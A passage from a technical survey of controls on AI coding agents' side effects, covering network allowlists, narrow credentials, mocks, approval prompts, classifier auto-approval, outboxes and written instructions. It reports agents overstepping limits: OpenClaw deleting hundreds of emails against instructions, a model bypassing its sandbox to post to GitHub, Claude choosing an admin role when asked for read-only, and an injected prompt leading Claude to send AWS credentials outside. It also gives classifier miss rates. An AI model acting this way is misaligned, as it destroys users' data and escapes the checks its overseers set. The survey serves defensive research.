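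Cursor also adds a user's personal allowlist to the project's, and GitHub adds an organisation's allowlist to each repository's, so a person who reviews only one list underestimates what the agent can reach.

Administrators can limit this growth. In April 2026, GitHub let organisations set the firewall for all their repositories in one place and forbid local additions (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). Anthropic and Cursor offer comparable controls. Under these controls, a developer who needs a new host has to wait for an administrator.

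In Claude Code's auto mode, Claude instead names the hosts that a command needs, the mode's classifier reviews them together with the command, and the permission ends when the command does. The list of allowed hosts therefore doesn't grow, but unlike a fixed list, this protection depends on the classifier's judgement.

### Fewer prompts

Agent developers promote sandboxes partly because sandboxed agents interrupt the user less. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Its sandbox reduced prompts by 84%. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that when they ask to leave the sandbox, it is most often for internet access.

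Anthropic counts prompts and Cursor counts stops, so the larger figure doesn't mean a better sandbox, and neither figure measures safety. A user who sees 16 prompts instead of 100 may read them more carefully, but may also be quick to approve a request for "internet access" when the agent needs it to finish the task.

Anthropic gives a better argument for limiting network access, based on an internal exercise. A tester persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code that looked like routine instructions but included a step to send the user's AWS credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The model had no obvious reason to refuse, because the instruction came from its own user. Restricting which addresses Claude could contact would have blocked the request without anyone having to judge intent, and it would block an honest mistake in the same way.

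A restriction can also reveal mistakes that the agent doesn't report. When GitHub's firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the pull request that lists the address and the command that tried to reach it. The owner of the newsletter shop would learn from such a warning that her test had tried to contact the live mail service.

### The cost in finished tasks

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much security restrictions reduce the work agents complete. They ran 12 combinations of model and harness three times on each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. The loosest of three security levels had no restrictions, and the middle level removed administrator rights. The strictest level also limited outbound connections to a fixed allowlist, made most of the file system read-only and restricted privileges further.

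At the strictest level, every combination finished fewer tasks and cost more. Success rates fell by between 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 and 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok 4.5 had the largest rise in cost, 167%, while GPT-5.6 Luna cost only 16% more but its success rate fell by 18.0 points. The additional failures were mostly runs that ran out of time or ended with a wrong answer.

These losses don't measure the effect of the allowlist alone, and Davidovich and colleagues don't claim that they do. Results for two of the combinations suggest that it accounts for little of the lost success:

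| Combination | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |

Luna lost 15.3 of its 18.0 points before any network limit applied. Grok 4.5 scored slightly higher at the strictest level than at the middle one, but with only three attempts per task, such a small difference may be chance. Its cost rose another 51% between those two levels, so the network and file limits together may have meant more work for the same result.

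Seven of the tasks required something that the strictest policy forbids. An agent that had solved all seven without restrictions would lose 7.9 points on those tasks alone, however well it adapted. The researchers didn't tell the agents about the restrictions, so a blocked connection looked like an ordinary fault. Claude Code names the blocked host in the command's result, which may prevent pointless attempts.

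### No measurement of prevented side effects

No controlled study seems to have measured how many unintended side effects a network restriction prevents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* found only one paper on outbound network control among the 39 it reviewed. None of the access-control papers in the review dealt with agents that overstep on harmless tasks, and most of the defences it describes are meant to stop attackers.

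The case for restrictions therefore rests on how they work and on incidents in which one was missing or failed. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its test incidents, which is reasonable because the models couldn't have attacked real companies without a network route to them. But models can sometimes get around restrictions, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it bypassed its sandbox to post a result on GitHub.

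Researchers could easily design a controlled test. They could run a benchmark of harmless tasks in which agents sometimes overstep, with and without an allowlist, and count the unwanted effects and the finished tasks. They would have to choose the permitted domains as a real operator would, based on what each task needs, because blocking every service in the benchmark would prevent all effects on those services, while permitting them all would prevent almost none.

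## Controls on single actions: approval, credentials, staging and undo

An allowlist that includes the newsletter shop's mail service permits both a test message to the owner and a campaign to every customer. Distinguishing between them requires controls on single actions. The owner sets up some of these controls before the agent starts, for example by choosing which keys it can use. Others apply when the agent proposes a command, or hold back the command's effects after it runs.

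### Narrow credentials

A service checks the caller's credential on every request, and many services let the owner give each credential its own permissions. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, these lines create a role for the agent that can read every existing table and change none:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO agent;
```

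If a script logs in with this role and tries to delete a subscriber, the database rejects the request, whether it came from the agent's own code, a library or an install script. The database checks the actual request, which it has to interpret anyway to carry it out, while an analyser has to predict the request from the program's text. A permission only has to cover deletion, but a command filter has to cover every way of doing it. Zhong and colleagues point out that a filter against deleting files would have to block `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and countless alternatives.

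A script with a read-only role can still change data if it calls a function whose author set it to run with the function owner's privileges. The call can look like a read, as in `SELECT refund_order(17)`. PostgreSQL also has a read-only setting for sessions, but it is much weaker than a read-only role because a script can turn it off.

If staging has its own keys and the agent's machine holds only those, a script that contacts production by mistake, as in the newsletter case, can't log in. A token limited to staging would also have prevented the PocketOS deletion, unless staging and production shared the volume.

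Short-lived credentials reduce the risk from keys that people leave in files and forget. AWS, for example, can issue credentials that expire after an hour. Expiry does little to prevent mistakes that the agent makes while the credentials are valid, and the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds. A server created with temporary credentials also keeps running after they expire.

Some providers don't let users limit what a credential can do. Telegram, for example, gives each bot a single token for everything the bot can do. The Antigravity user could still have restricted where test messages went by creating a second bot for tests and adding it only to the internal chat, because a Telegram bot can't write to people who have never contacted it or to groups it hasn't joined. Other providers offer permissions, but these may be too coarse. The newsletter function needs a mail key that allows sending,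 and such a key may not limit the recipients.

The main objection to narrow credentials is that somebody has to find out which permissions a task needs, while a broad token is quicker to create. Leaving this job to the agent is risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Claude, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automatic check stopped it. There is also no evidence on how many side effects narrow credentials prevent. Davidovich and colleagues removed administrator rights and measured how much this reduced task completion, but didn't count side effects.

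### Mocks, test modes and dry runs

Code can also run against a substitute for the real service. A substitute's failures are easy to miss because the test often passes anyway.

A mock is a fake object that takes the place of part of a program. Suppose the agent tries to make the newsletter test safe like this:

```python
from unittest.mock import patch
from shop import MailClient, load_subscribers, send_newsletter

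def test_send_newsletter():
    with patch("shop.MailClient"):
        client = MailClient(os.environ["MAIL_API_KEY"])
        ...
```

Here `patch` replaces the name `MailClient` inside the `shop` module. But the import line has already copied that name into the test file, where it still refers to the real client, so every customer gets the email. Patching the name in the test file would have worked.

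A vendor's test mode accepts requests without charging cards or delivering messages. The API key often selects the mode. The owner can put a test key in the harness's environment before the agent starts, and because `load_dotenv` doesn't overwrite existing variables by default, the test key takes precedence over the live key in the .env file. If she misspells the variable's name, the live key loads without any error. Test mode also covers only one vendor, so a test payment may still cause the shop's own code to send a real order confirmation through a different service.

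A mail catcher accepts messages as a mail server would but shows them in a browser instead of delivering them. It works for programs that send mail by SMTP, the standard mail protocol. The newsletter shop's client calls a web service with a key, so its messages never reach the catcher. Amazon's mail service is safer for new accounts because it lets them send only to addresses the owner has verified and to Amazon's own test addresses, so a mistaken campaign would fail whatever the code did.

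A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it, but different commands check very different things. With `--dry-run`, AWS's command for starting servers tests only whether the caller has permission, so it gives no warning about the price. Home-made dry runs can leave out an effect altogether, as in this invented function:

```python
def close_inactive_accounts(dry_run=True):
    for person in inactive_subscribers():
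        mail.send(person, "Your account is closing")
        if not dry_run:
            database.delete(person)
```

The flag protects the accounts, but everyone on the list still gets the email.

### What a person sees before approving

Many harnesses ask the user to approve a command before it runs, but the prompt often gives the user too little information to judge the command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Some show only "Allow this action?"

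Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex approval prompt from a session in which the user had asked to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the change with `sed -i` and searched for the result. It also gave the user the option to approve `sed -i`, which can edit almost any file, from then on. Short commands can reveal even less about what they will do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the whole script run.

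Even if the harness displays a long script in full, the user has to find the line that contacts an outside service and work out which key it loads. A prompt such as "Send 'Test issue' to 4,812 subscribers?" would be much more useful, but generating it requires information about the effect that a harness about to run `pytest` doesn't have. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a screen that links a request to earlier steps and shows their combined effect. This also requires a record of those steps.

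People also pay less attention as prompts accumulate, a problem called approval fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that earlier research found this effect for repeated warnings in general, mostly outside software development. In 80 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, users had set the agent to run without asking.

Anthropic tested approval fatigue with 1,053 paid testers in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, though part of that drop may be because people who click quickly see more prompts.

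Testers with nothing of their own at stake may be less careful than developers on their own systems. But other data from the company suggest that developers also approve commands without much care. The rules that users write to avoid prompts are better evidence of this than the high approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, because most commands are harmless. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules covered anything run with `python` or `node`. A rule that covers `python` lets any Python script send email or order servers without a prompt.

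Users do examine some requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Asking them to approve a plan once might therefore make better use of their attention, although the newsletter shop's owner would not have foreseen the problem from a plan to "run the tests".

### Classifiers that approve on the user's behalf

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier. It has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans since 14 August 2026. Reading files and editing them inside the project needs no check. Shell commands, web requests and calls to external tools go to the classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and then reasons about anything it flagged.

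The classifier that screens Claude Code's tool calls receives the user's messages and the calls themselves. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or the results of earlier calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

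In Anthropic's tests, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls and missed 17% of oversteps. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of oversteps. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions, and it says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Few people seem to do that. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six dangerous commands that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users choose their mode, so the two groups may have been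 doing different work.

An independent test gave much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 128 vague requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, such as cancelling "my stale job" for a given ticket, in a simulated environment where similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81.0%). Of the allowed actions, 51 were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. The files stood in for outside systems, so removing a line from one counted as deleting a stored object. The 81% is hard to apply elsewhere because editing a local file usually has no such effect, although some projects update live systems automatically from files.

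The classifier itself judged 91 unsafe actions and allowed 64 of them. It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it judged. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with the 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The results of the four tests suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on how clear the danger is:

| Test of auto mode | Unsafe actions | Missed |
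|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands from the study with testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Anthropic, real cases of overstepping | 52 | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, vague requests, excluding file edits | 91 | 70.3% |

The tests also took place months apart, and the company improved the classifier in between.

Cursor has a similar feature, Auto-review. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe testing it on 6,122 labelled actions from the company's own sessions, along with artificial cases such as an agent changing production data. They ran cases repeatedly and tightened the policy when the classifier's results for the same case varied. In use, Auto-review blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and interrupts about 7% of chats at least once. The company does not report what share of harmful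 actions it misses.

Small miss rates add up. If a classifier misses a share $m$ of unwanted actions and an agent attempts $k$ of them, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1-m)^k,$$

provided the misses are independent. With $m = 0.17$, that is 53% after four attempts. Misses probably cluster in practice, because a classifier that misreads a request once may misread it again.

If one call in 10,000 overstepped (an invented rate), the company with 500 agents and 200,000 tool calls a day would have 20 oversteps a day. The classifier would let three or four of them through. It would also wrongly block about 800 harmless calls a day, so only about one block in 49 would be correct. A wrong block does little harm if the agent finds another route, but a person reviewing the blocks would find mostly false alarms.

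In the newsletter example, auto mode's classifier would receive the owner's request, the test the agent wrote and the `pytest` command. It might treat the name `send_newsletter` as a sign of risk. But it doesn't receive the results of earlier commands, so it may be unable to determine whether the key is live. Cursor's classifier can open files in the project, which helps only if the file containing the key shows whether it is live.

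### Holding an email in an outbox

Nobody can recall a delivered email, so the dependable way to undo one is to delay sending it. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a system that does this for an agent's tool calls. A programmer writes a short adapter for each tool, which states what kind of effect the tool has and how to reverse it, if possible. In their example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email:

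1. The agent makes the three bookings. Because it can cancel them, Atomix carries them out immediately and returns the real confirmations.
2. The agent calls the email tool. The adapter stores the message and replies that it is in the queue.
3. When no calls are pending, Atomix closes the list of effects and waits for any earlier work on the same bookings to finish.
4. If everything succeeded, Atomix sends the email. If the flight booking failed, it discards the email and cancels the other bookings.

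Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix, which holds emails before sending them, on 500 workflows that should not have ended in an email, for example because a tool failed or a check rejected the result. Atomix sent none of these emails, and it sent all 500 in a matching set of valid workflows. A system that relied on compensation sent 400 of the unwanted emails. Two other methods also sent none once the researchers had connected them to the email tool, so the benefit comes from holding the message rather than from Atomix's particular design. When the researchers labelled the email with the wrong kind of effect, 300 unwanted emails were sent. Atomix adds only microseconds to each call, although holding an email delays its arrival.

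Atomix releases an email if the workflow finishes normally, even if the operator never wanted it sent. A programmer can add a check, but has to decide what to check for. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of these checks. It makes file changes in a separate copy, holds outgoing actions in an outbox and records which results each action drew on. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the team's chat. Each step looks normal, but Cordon can block the message before release because the record shows that it derives from a secret.

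In 45 risky workflows, an unprotected agent committed the harmful effect every time. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover, so the perfect score mainly shows that the rules work as intended. Average task time, including the wait for approval, rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when every risky step was approved. It fell to 23.6 seconds when every risky step was refused, because runs ended early. On parts of two standard benchmarks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

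Both systems can hold only what passes through them, which is a serious limit for agents that write code. Atomix handles calls to its adapters, but a script can contact the mail service directly. Cordon runs commands without network access by default. When a tool needs the network, Cordon sends its traffic through a proxy that allows certain hosts and records the connections. If the mail service were one of those hosts, the newsletter test would apparently send its email before the final check. To hold that email, the owner would have to block all network access except through a mail adapter.

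An outbox also doesn't suit tasks that need an answer, such as negotiating a price.

Holding changes back is easier for files. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them and shows the agent what each command changed. In 8 of 11 tasks with a hidden harmful effect, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. A service can offer something similar by delaying deletions, as Railway now does. The delay protects its customers regardless of what code sent the request.

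### Written instructions

The easiest control to add is an instruction in the prompt telling the agent to wait for approval. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she agreed. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer to end the program.

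Yue had used the same procedure on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to compress its record of the session and lost her instruction in the process. This is her own diagnosis, but it is consistent with the 28 reports in which Zhong and colleagues found the same cause. The incident also shows a weakness of test copies, since the small inbox never triggered the compression.

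Afterwards the agent told her that it had saved the rule to its memory and would ask in future. A rule in a file that the harness reloads is less likely to disappear than one in a conversation, but the model can still fail to follow it. Crane's project rules did not stop the deletion at PocketOS.

Qu and colleagues found that Claude Code overstepped far more often when the prompt didn't state its limits, so an operator should state them but shouldn't rely on them to prevent irreversible actions. Google offers a permission that lets a program read Gmail messages but not change them. With only that permission, Yue's agent could still have made its suggestions, but Gmail would have blocked the deletions.

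### Which control addresses which route

No experiment has compared all these controls, so the entries below are judgements based on how each one works and on the separate tests.

| Control | Agent does more than asked | Agent mistakes production for a test system | Agent repeats a call | Dependency acts on its own | Paid resources keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Strong where the task needs only reading | Strong if only staging keys are available | None | Partial, since the package has the same permissions | Partial, by refusing some orders |
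| Mocks and test modes | Partial | Strong if the code really uses them | Repeats do no harm in the test | None | None |
| Approval by a person | Partial, and weaker after many prompts | Weak, because the command looks the same | Partial | Weak | Weak, since nothing prompts the user to delete them |
| Classifier | Good for clear cases, poor for vague requests | Partial | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Outbox | Only if a check rejects the effect | Only if a check rejects the effect | Good if repeats keep the same key | Weak unless the network is closed | None |
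| Written instructions | Partial | Partial | Weak | None | Partial, as a reminder to delete them |
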